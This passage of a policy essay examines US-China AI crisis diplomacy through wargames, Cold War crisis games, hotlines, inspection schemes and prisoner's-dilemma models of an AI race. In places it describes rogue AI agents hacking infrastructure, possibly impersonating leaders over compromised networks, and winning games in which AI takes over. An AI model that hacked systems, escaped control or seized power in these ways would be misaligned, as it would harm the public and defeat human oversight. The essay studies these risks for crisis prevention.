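A winner could break its promise once nobody could punish it. The facilitators suggest building technical safeguards into the AI and letting other states oversee its development to check that the safeguards are there. They say this would give foreigners unprecedented access to a state's most sensitive national security project. A promise that rivals could believe might therefore need more intrusive inspection than a compute cap would.

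The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. China's claim to Taiwan and Russia's annexations make it hard even to settle whose autonomy counts. If Western countries had to rely on Chinese AI, they might keep their governments but have to use systems that follow Beijing's censorship rules.

Mueller's general advice on reassurance gives little reason to expect governments to believe reassurances easily. Reputations change slowly, and suspicious governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Inducements work best when they bring continuing benefits that depend on good behavior, whereas under an autonomy guarantee the loser would hold back now in return for a promise of good treatment later.

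Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to promises of peaceful use applies here too, since a sincere leader might still lose control of its AI. They would rather rely on vulnerability to sabotage. Mueller counts this vulnerability among the possible forms of reassurance, but he notes that it would be hard to arrange for an American AI industry so large and spread across several private companies. It would also stop working once the leader could block an attack.

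### How exercises could test these claims

All three proposals assume that the trailing side acts on what it expects to lose. RAND's report on Two Moonshots offers some support, saying that players' views of the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. This is the analysts' interpretation of six runs, none of which included a Chinese team. An organizer could test this assumption by telling half the groups that AGI's advantages would take years to arrive and the other half that they would arrive within months, then comparing the number of attacks. If the numbers were similar, Mueller's recommendation that the leading state avoid overselling AGI's military potential would have little support.

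There is evidence that players want resilience, but not that it deters attacks. Smith and colleagues report that players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency made strengthening critical infrastructure before a crisis one of three priorities. The attackers in those games were rogue AI agents, which may not weigh the consequences of an attack as a government does. In a better test, a live team would play the trailing power, and the leader's data centers would be concentrated in some games and dispersed in others. Organizers could count the attacks and ask the trailing players afterward whether they saw the dispersal as defense or as preparation to race ahead.

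To test verified limits, researchers could run games under the same compute cap and give inspectors to only some of the trailing teams. If inspected leaders faced as many attacks as uninspected ones, verification would not be having the effect its supporters expect. Some games could also rule out sabotage, to see whether teams still accept a cap without the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja consider necessary. Researchers should record who kept the agreement as well as who signed it, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that defections were common.

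Testing the autonomy guarantee requires measuring whether trailing players believe it. Before the last turn, each trailing player could privately write down the probability that the leader would keep its word, and organizers could compare these estimates with which players attacked. Intelligence Rising already has opposing teams, but its published results don't include this comparison.

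## What Cold War crisis games found about the same moves

The AI exercises alone can't show whether their players are unusually aggressive or cautious, but they can be compared with Cold War crisis games. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, American officials and analysts played out confrontations over Berlin, Vietnam and a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and the US government has since declassified many of the records. Nobody in these games was racing to build AI, so they are most useful for studying what players do near the nuclear threshold and whether a rival understands the signals it receives.

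### Two versions of one game at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups of researchers at RAND built rival versions of the Cold War Game, which covered the contest between the superpowers in general, not one particular crisis. The mathematicians wanted results they could analyze with game theory, so they reduced political behavior to numbers. The social scientists thought the numbers merely hid the designers' judgments. They let their players argue and improvise in as realistic a setting as they could make.

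*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study based on RAND's archives, compares the results of the mathematicians' and social scientists' games. Players of the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison later wrote that its players felt a "crushing responsibility" and became extremely cautious. Some who had called for bold policies in their classes and publications behaved as timidly as the governments they had criticized.

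The study attributes this restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. It argues that fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, since that fear should have restrained both groups. But the two games also differed in their rules and players, and players who lost cities only on a mathematician's scoresheet may never have feared retaliation.

Whatever the exact cause, the same institution produced opposite results on the same subject by changing the game's design. The results of the AI exercises may also depend on their design. Intelligence Rising, which keeps scores for power and budget, lies somewhere between the two versions.

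*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) described the social scientists' method after about five years of work on it. Goldhamer and Speier valued it for teaching, for testing a strategy in advance of real events, and for identifying problems that needed more research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the State Department adopted the method, so many later American games descend from the version in which players held back.

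### Berlin and Vietnam

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had run games at RAND, brought them to the Kennedy administration during the Berlin crisis of 1961. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall that August. The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) describes a September 8–11 game that tested how the United States should respond. Two teams of about four people, from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House, made four moves each, and an umpire could decide the results. A second game followed at Camp David three weeks later. The organizers planned to disguise the first game as a "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because they feared the damage if outsiders misread it.

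The entry records the format of the Berlin games but not the moves or the ending. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, remarked during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 that the crisis showed how realistic the games were. His remark is good evidence that the pressure felt familiar, but it doesn't show that players in the games chose the same moves as Kennedy and Khrushchev.

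The SIGMA games on Vietnam involved larger teams. According to the Hoover Institution, players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler. The summary accompanying the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. Over four days in April 1964, they tested the strategies Washington was considering for an escalating war.

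Middle- and senior-ranking officers and civilians of similar standing played the next summer's game, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965). The game ran for three moves from July 26 to 30, 1965, the week President Johnson announced a large increase in American troops. Senior officials returned for a game in September 1966, and the LBJ Library's *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966) has the subject heading "Vietnam Peace Negotiations". The series had begun by testing pressure, but in late 1967, less than four years later, more than 100 people took part in two simultaneous games about how to settle the war rather than win it.

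The Hoover Institution calls the SIGMA games a "chillingly accurate forecast" of the war and asks why their warnings failed to change Johnson's decisions. The praise deserves some skepticism, because people who know how a war turned out can easily find a forecast that came true. The failure to change decisions is harder to dismiss. Several of the players were advising the president, and they tried escalation in Vietnam even after watching it in a game. Organizers who invite members of Congress and cabinet officials to AI exercises hope that playing will have more influence on what those officials decide.

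### Why players held back from nuclear weapons

The best evidence on nuclear restraint comes from *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018), which examines archival records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. The opponents had nuclear weapons in some games but not in others. Senior political and military leaders took part and afterward discussed why they had acted as they did. Pauly coded their explanations for not using nuclear weapons into five categories.

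Players raised deterrence, meaning fear that the enemy would retaliate, in 12 of the 26 games. In nine, they doubted that nuclear weapons would be practically useful, often because conventional weapons seemed likely to work better. In eight, they worried about their country's reputation. Only one game's record contains an argument about precedent. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), a review of the study, gives the number of games with ethical arguments as both two and three. Several reasons could appear in the same game.

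These numbers are counts of reasons for restraint, not of games without nuclear use, so dividing any of them by 26 doesn't give the probability that players will hold back. The organizers also almost never ran the same scenario twice, and restraint means less in a crisis that hardly calls for nuclear weapons than in one where an army is about to collapse. Ludvik points out that the study describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO didn't intervene, it's no surprise that the players didn't use nuclear weapons.

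The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the American players still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong. In EPSILON 72, for example, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited action and that nobody could assure them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence alone, but it might equally count as doubt about the weapons' usefulness. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and practicality was the only reason given in one. The other three reasons never appeared by themselves, so they may matter only in combination.

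Researchers also disagree about what the lack of moral arguments means. Ludvik takes it as evidence against a nuclear taboo, the idea that policymakers have come to regard using nuclear weapons as simply wrong. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that a similar silence at RAND arose because people are poor at explaining their own decisions and defense experts had learned to leave morality out of professional conversation. A player horrified by a nuclear strike might therefore have called it impractical. The transcripts can't settle the disagreement, because players would have said the same things under either explanation.

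Pauly found that the senior players were much more cautious than the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Many of the players in the AI exercises are students, volunteers or junior analysts. If the difference still holds, these exercises may exaggerate how far real governments would escalate.

The pattern did not hold in a later game, SCYLLA III-73, in which American players used 54 nuclear weapons in Iran to save the country from a Soviet invasion. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a January 1974 memo that was optimistic about the result because limited use might serve as a signal and prevent a wider conflict. This is one game, and it falls just outside Pauly's period, but it shows that American officials could see dozens of nuclear explosions as a way to calm a crisis.

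### What happened in Proud Prophet

The 1983 game Proud Prophet tested that idea on a far larger scale. Jones, a retired Pentagon official, reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026). Several hundred people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the State Department played it around the clock for 12 days. Schelling had proposed the game and led the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions while stand-ins played their parts in the room. Americans played the Soviet side, using Moscow's war plans as US experts understood them.

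The crisis opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible and then prepared to defend the border. When the Soviet-led invasion came, NATO forces held at first, and the Soviet side attacked air bases with chemical weapons. Once the defenses began to fail, Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells.

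The Soviet team replied in kind. The front stabilized, but both sides moved on to larger nuclear weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and then to long-range ones that were aimed at military targets but also hit cities. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear attack that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage. The game ended with about half a billion people dead.

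The Soviet team treated a few American nuclear strikes as a reason to hit back harder, though American planners had assumed the strikes would persuade Moscow to accept a ceasefire. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game and later wrote about it in *The Second Nuclear Age*, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterward abandoned the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, the firing of missiles before an incoming attack lands.

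Much of this story comes from memory. The Pentagon has released the after-action report in heavily redacted form, without its findings, so the account in War Room relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber and a newspaper article. Karber, who helped create the game and served as Weinberger's stand-in, knows it as well as anyone, but he was speaking 39 years later about his own project. The account also contradicts itself by placing two of the long-range strikes at Baltiysk and near Kaliningrad, both in the European part of the Soviet Union, and then saying that this region was still untouched. The general course of the game is probably right, since two insiders describe it, but the order of the strikes and the number of deaths are less certain.

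Proud Prophet and Pauly's study don't necessarily contradict each other. Pauly's players debated whether to use nuclear weapons at all, sometimes in a war as limited as Vietnam. Proud Prophet began with biological weapons and an invasion, and was meant to test existing war plans, which already contained the sequence the American team followed, from conventional defense through deliberate escalation to general nuclear attack. The game is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when leaders follow such a plan than about what they would choose without one. It was also run only once, and Americans had to guess what the Soviets would decide.

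### Did crisis games lead to the hotline?

The hotline that failed to build trust in Proud Prophet had a real counterpart, the direct emergency link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Crisis gaming sometimes gets part of the credit, on the reasoning that games such as Schelling's showed officials how easily messages between rivals go astray, and that some of those officials then pressed for a better channel.

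The dates are consistent with American crisis games having influenced the 1963 hotline agreement, but the Cuban Missile Crisis is a simpler explanation. During the crisis, in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Both governments had just experienced the problem the hotline was meant to solve, so the Soviet government did not need an American game to discover it. The agreement's text specifies the equipment and how the parties will maintain it, but does not mention gaming.

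The records of the games add little evidence that they led to the hotline. The Hoover Institution says the September 1961 game was meant to test the American response in Berlin, and doesn't mention communication between the two capitals. McNaughton's remark connects Schelling's games to the missile crisis, but it is about how realistic the games were. A memo in which an American negotiator cited a game as a reason for the hotline would be stronger evidence. The games may have prepared some officials to welcome the idea, but nothing in the evidence here shows that they caused it.

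### From missiles to AI

The clearest lesson for AI crises is that explaining a limited attack may not prevent escalation when the victim has no reason to trust the explanation. Supporters of MAIM hope that a rival will read the sabotage of a training run as a warning about AI and nothing more. American planners had similar hopes for small nuclear strikes, but in Proud Prophet the other side responded with larger ones even though it had a hotline and heard the explanation. One game can't show that sabotage would provoke the same response, and sabotage kills far fewer people than nuclear strikes.

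Pauly's reasons for restraint are less reassuring for lower-level moves such as sabotage. Players feared nuclear retaliation partly because the target would know who had attacked. A government that sabotages a data center may hope that nobody can prove it did, which makes both retaliation and damage to its reputation look less likely. Practicality could even favor an attack. Cold War players often held back from using nuclear weapons because they thought conventional ones would do the job, but a team that believes its rival is weeks from AGI may see no gentler option that would work in time.

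The two kinds of crisis also differ in how much each side can see of the other's capabilities. American intelligence overestimated Soviet missile forces in the late 1950s, but satellites then made it possible to count launchers, and an umpire could give each team a fairly realistic picture of the other's arsenal. Progress in AI is much harder to see, since a count of chips misses improvements in software. A team that holds back in an AI game may be trusting that its rival isn't about to pull ahead, and it can't check this the way a Cold War team could check for new missile silos.

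The players Davison described could also wait without giving the other side a chance to win outright. It isn't clear that they would have stayed so cautious if each turn spent talking had carried that risk, as it might in a race for AGI.

Private companies complicate de-escalation in a way that has no close parallel in the Cold War games. The teams at RAND and in the Pentagon represented governments, and the defense contractors that built missiles had no authority to launch them. Intelligence Rising gives companies their own teams. A president who promises Beijing a pause in an AI crisis needs a company to carry it out, so Beijing has to decide whether to believe both the president and the company.

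## Does direct contact between leaders calm a crisis?

American players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises were most eager to work with China once they knew it hadn't attacked them. In the first turn, when they couldn't yet tell who was behind the cyberattack, their plans for China ranged from confronting it to bringing it into a broad coalition against terrorists. In the second turn, they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible, and players in all four runs said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital.

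A conversation might have been more useful a turn earlier. The briefing reported similar attacks around the world, so Chinese officials may have had damage of their own to describe. Players worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive responses. The findings that Smith and colleagues published don't mention anyone proposing to ask Beijing what it knew. Players instead asked for better American attribution tools.

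To prepare for the later conversation, they recommended setting up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger of rogue AI. They also asked for diplomatic plans, because they thought it would be hard to organize international cooperation in the time the scenario allowed. In one of the four runs, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need secure lines. Otherwise, an AI that controlled the network might listen in or impersonate one of the speakers.

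Players also feared that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter that. A president who followed all of this advice might ask Xi Jinping for help while sending warships toward Taiwan, and Xi would have to decide which message to believe. The four runs had 50 players in total, but nobody played Xi, so the runs can't show whether contacting him would have helped.

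### Talks that start too late

In Intelligence Rising, someone responds on China's behalf. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but these usually failed to satisfy both states because time had run out. This is the facilitators' impression of 43 games, and they don't report how many had late negotiations or how many of those negotiations failed.

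Part of the shortage of time comes from the game itself. A session ends after a few hours, whereas real leaders could talk again the next day, and with only two policy actions per turn, talks leave less room for other moves. But the facilitators also noticed that governments in the game made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events, as real governments often do.

Starting talks earlier wouldn't necessarily help. At the beginning of a race both sides may expect to win, so neither has much reason to concede anything. Organizers could test whether earlier talks help by requiring them in the first turn of some games and comparing the outcomes with those of the other games.

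### What a call can settle

A call is most likely to calm a crisis that is based on a mistake. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart and told him that no attack was coming, which Beijing could confirm by waiting.

It is harder to deny responsibility for something that has already happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it's unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He thinks a hotline would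 be a step in the right direction.

A bare denial over that hotline would be worth little, because a guilty government would also deny it. Washington would do better to send evidence, such as the agents' activity logs or proof that the agents had broken into American systems as well. Sharing the logs might also make the denial more credible because Washington would be taking a risk: the logs could reveal how an American company's best AI works.

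Leaders can also agree to pause. If they agree to keep their navies away from Taiwan for two days, satellites will show whether each side complies, but a pause in AI training is much harder to see from outside.

Leaders have the most trouble settling by phone what a country will do once it is much stronger. This commitment problem is behind many arguments for preventive attack, and elections make it worse. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that American elections disrupted long-term strategy, so Beijing would have to trust the next president as well as the current one.

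Enthusiasm for calling Beijing in Robot Insurgency may therefore not carry over to a race for AGI. Once the rogue agents were identified, Washington and Beijing had a common enemy and could help each other without settling who would be stronger afterward. In a crisis like Two Moonshots, where China announces a crash program to build AGI, the call would be about who ends up stronger.

### Stalling and threatening

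Skeptics of direct contact argue that leaders use it to stall or to threaten. Stalling is especially attractive in an AI race because, while the presidents talk, the leading company can keep training its model and the trailing government can keep preparing to sabotage it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down.

The Cuban Missile Crisis offers an example of each. On October 18, 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy at the White House that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles. Nine days later, his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that the missiles had to go, and also told him privately that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. The warning was a threat, but the offer gave the Soviets a way to back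 down.

A threatening call can therefore still succeed. MAIM depends on a government telling its rival which projects it would sabotage. A leader who hears the threat privately can also back down without the public watching. The greater danger is probably that leaders won't believe what they hear, which made the hotline useless in the Cold War game Proud Prophet.

Neither Intelligence Rising nor Robot Insurgency reports a comparison of crises with and without a call, so supporters and skeptics of contact still have no answer. A useful experiment would give only some groups a direct line. Observers would record whether each caller asked a question, denied an attack, made an offer or made a threat, then count the hostile moves in the next turn. They would also need to know what the callers were secretly doing, because a quiet turn may mean only that one side is successfully stalling.

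### Whether Beijing picks up

In a real crisis, a rival may not answer the phone, though game designers usually assume it will. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. Chinese officials didn't answer calls from the American embassy for hours. In February 2023, right after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and Beijing refused.

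Beijing has also cut off contact as punishment. It canceled talks between senior commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments resumed military contacts after President Biden met Xi in November 2023. In that case good relations between the leaders restored the hotline, although a hotline is supposed to help restore good relations.

A common explanation is that Beijing thinks reliable crisis links would encourage American ships and planes to operate closer to its coast. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position. Either reason could apply to an AI incident. If Chinese officials need twelve hours to agree on what to say about a rogue agent, for example, the agent could spread in the meantime. A facilitator could build this into a game by leaving an American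 call unanswered for a turn and seeing whether the team waits or escalates.

Unofficial meetings between experts, known as track-two dialogues, let the two sides discuss such problems before a crisis. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held them on AI and national security since 2019. The participants can explain how their governments are likely to interpret an incident, though they won't decide whether to answer.

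### The channel announced in September 2026

Washington and Beijing have since agreed to create an official channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements the two governments made on September 25 and 26, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both include the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and Beijing said "in November".

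The first session had already taken place during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing reported by 秦 (2026) in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

If the trade negotiators also end up running the incident channel, Beijing may answer more readily than it has answered the Pentagon, because the negotiators already talk often. But they don't command military forces, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt their contacts. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

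The sentences that create the channel don't define an incident or specify who will answer. In The Straits Times, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that the next round would move on to specific problems. The post suggests that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.

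Even a president who wants to share information can share only what he knows. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more authority over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies. If a company in either country hid the escape of an AI agent from its own government, its president might deny the incident in good faith, and the other side would later conclude that he had lied.

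### What has come of it

On November 10, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. These exchanges would make a call more useful, because officials who know how the other side tests its models can better judge what it tells them about an accident.

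Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and reports Trump's assurance that the two countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. He may well have meant it, but the assurance depends on both men staying in office and on good terms.

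The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's summary said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

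In a real crisis, an American officer might approve an operation and let AI choose the targets. Washington could then say it had kept its word, and Beijing could accuse it of breaking the agreement. Biden and Xi had agreed to a narrower rule in November 2024, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Exercise designers could write one in which an automated system has fired and each leader has to explain to the other who approved it.

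The dialogue's second session was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網, which says the two teams had been working out the agenda and participants online and in person. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described the session as upcoming. By then, two months after the announcement, the public record consisted of preparations and statements of intent, with no account of either government using the channel in an incident. Its value in a crisis was therefore unproven.

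A dispute over chips did test relations between the leaders. Three days before they met in Shenzhen, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the restrictions a violation of understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. On November 24, however, the ministry extended a pause on its own curbs on US-bound exports of gallium and other minerals used in chips and military equipment.

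Direct contact between the leaders may help explain this restraint, since Beijing appeared to be trying to manage the dispute with Trump personally, and the two leaders expected to meet again in December. But Xi had other reasons to avoid a fight. He wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and his government was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that Beijing might still act later.

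## Do offers of inspection and limits on computing power hold?

A team that wants to slow an AI race has to offer its rival terms as well as talks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in Intelligence Rising have agreed to slow development, build the most advanced AI together, or coordinate their AI safety research. Policy proposals outside the games are more specific. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

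Sharing safety research requires a country to reveal the least. A company can publish a method for testing an AI without showing how it built the AI, although some safety research also reveals how to make AI more capable. A joint project reveals the most, since engineers from both countries would work on the same model and learn each other's methods.

A cap on computing power requires an inventory of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an agreement that sets a threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must check all compute above the threshold for violations. The parties can define the threshold as a total number of calculations or as calculations per second, and they must also agree on which types of chip to track. A lower threshold catches smaller violations but requires each country to open more of its data centers to inspectors.

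Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report results separately for inspections or limits on computing power, so the evidence from the simulations is about agreements to slow down or share AI development in general.

### Treaties and secret defections

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that few of its 43 games produced an agreement of this kind, and that cheating was common in those that did. They don't say how many games had an agreement or how many of the agreements failed. In one of their examples, the Microsoft team signed a treaty not to advance AI's capabilities until safety research was complete, then continued the forbidden research in secret.

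The game has an optional rule called the defection check. After the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat. Usually at least one party with substantial resources for AI research tried to cheat anyway.

The rules assume that verification works, so the check can't test whether it does. The check can show how willing players are to cheat, but asking may lead a player who had intended to honor the treaty to consider cheating, because the question reveals that it is possible and how difficult it would be. Facilitators could learn more by recording the difficulty and each secret answer, then comparing how often players cheated under weak and strong verification.

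Although deception was common, players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones, so a treaty between the two governments could fail even if both presidents meant to keep it.

Teams were no more restrained when acting alone. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks well. This finding is much more specific than most of the facilitators' findings.

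### When cheating pays

The players who cheated may have been responding sensibly to their incentives. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting the risks. The first to get there receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Any acceleration also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

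Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. The expected payoffs then depend on the shared cost:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 54 for that country, 6 for the other |
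| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, because it gets 60 instead of 54.

Restraint can hold only if the shared cost, c, is larger than the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival. That gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 0.3 × 80, or 24. Governments could therefore make restraint more attractive by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, A − B, which a guarantee of the loser's autonomy is meant to do.

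Even at a cost of 30, restraint depends on trust. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate as well, since its payoff would be 30 rather than 6. The payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival is doing the same, a threshold that Abraham and colleagues don't calculate. Inspections could provide that confidence.

At a cost of 10, being confident that the rival is holding back isn't enough to sustain the agreement, because a country that knows this gains even more by cheating. Inspections would have to catch the cheating early enough for the honest country to respond. If a quick response raised the honest country's chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent, the cheater's expected payoff would fall from 74 to 58, slightly less than it would get by keeping the agreement.

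These numbers only illustrate the model, and nobody knows the real ones. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries face the same payoffs and see them the same way.

### Early offers and late ones

Governments can change course many times before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of the race. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game. If it doesn't, the countries collect the returns on ordinary AI progress and choose again. In one arrangement, both hold back until one cheats, then both race permanently.

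Let the returns in each round be 3 for each country if both hold back, 2 if both race and 5 for a country that races alone. With the other numbers unchanged and a shared cost of 10, a country's long-run payoffs are roughly these:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Keep the agreement | Cheat and get caught after one round | Cheat without ever getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87 | 73 | 119 |
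| 50 percent | 63 | 65.5 | 79 |

Each payoff is the country's expected return from AGI plus its returns from the rounds before AGI arrives. If p is the chance that a round passes without AGI, a country that keeps the agreement expects 0.5A + 0.5B from AGI itself and 3 from each earlier round, of which there are p/(1 − p) on average. With p at 0.9, the payoff is 60 + 27 = 87.

A country that expects to get caught cheating should keep the agreement when AGI is probably many rounds away, because cheating would end a calm that could benefit it for years, but it should cheat when AGI may arrive in the next round. Undetected cheating benefits the country in both cases, so the threat to resume the race cannot deter cheating without verification.

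An early agreement may therefore be easier to make, but it could collapse later. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round. If that chance instead rises as research advances, governments that were content with a deal at first may want to leave it near the end, when breaking it does the most harm.

Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In his model of the race, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike both make the competition worse. Repeated play may encourage restraint when the only alternative is to race, but discourage it when each side can also sabotage its rival.

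The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw the best chances of a good outcome when players recognized the size of the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Pausing before reaching AGI also frequently led to better outcomes, although the facilitators suspect that such pauses are less realistic. Hasty deals near the end of a game often led to defections, followed by cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

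The timing may not explain the difference, because teams that build trust early may be more cooperative in general and might have kept a late deal too. Late deals are also weakened by a game's known ending, which real crises lack. Nobody can punish cheating in the last turn, so players who expect it have less reason to cooperate in the turn before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, and the whole agreement can collapse. Abraham and colleagues note that rational players of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds would cheat in every round.

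Early agreements have other weaknesses. In some games, governments acted strongly on AI safety at the start and then turned to other goals. Even when every party kept a treaty to slow development, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI they eventually built was safe.

### Who makes the offer

The stronger side may find it easier to get a deal. A player in two of the AI Futures Project's games has described two deals, one led by Washington and one by Beijing. In the American-led deal, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The pause held, and humans easily kept control of the future.

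In the other game, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It considered both American dominance and a catastrophe caused by AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs easily won.

The player attributes the difference to what each government could do without a deal. If talks failed in the first game, Washington could still win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI, so Beijing was willing to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. Beijing made a counterproposal, but even an economic partner such as Brazil was afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, Beijing could try to catch up in computing power, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear an AI takeover.

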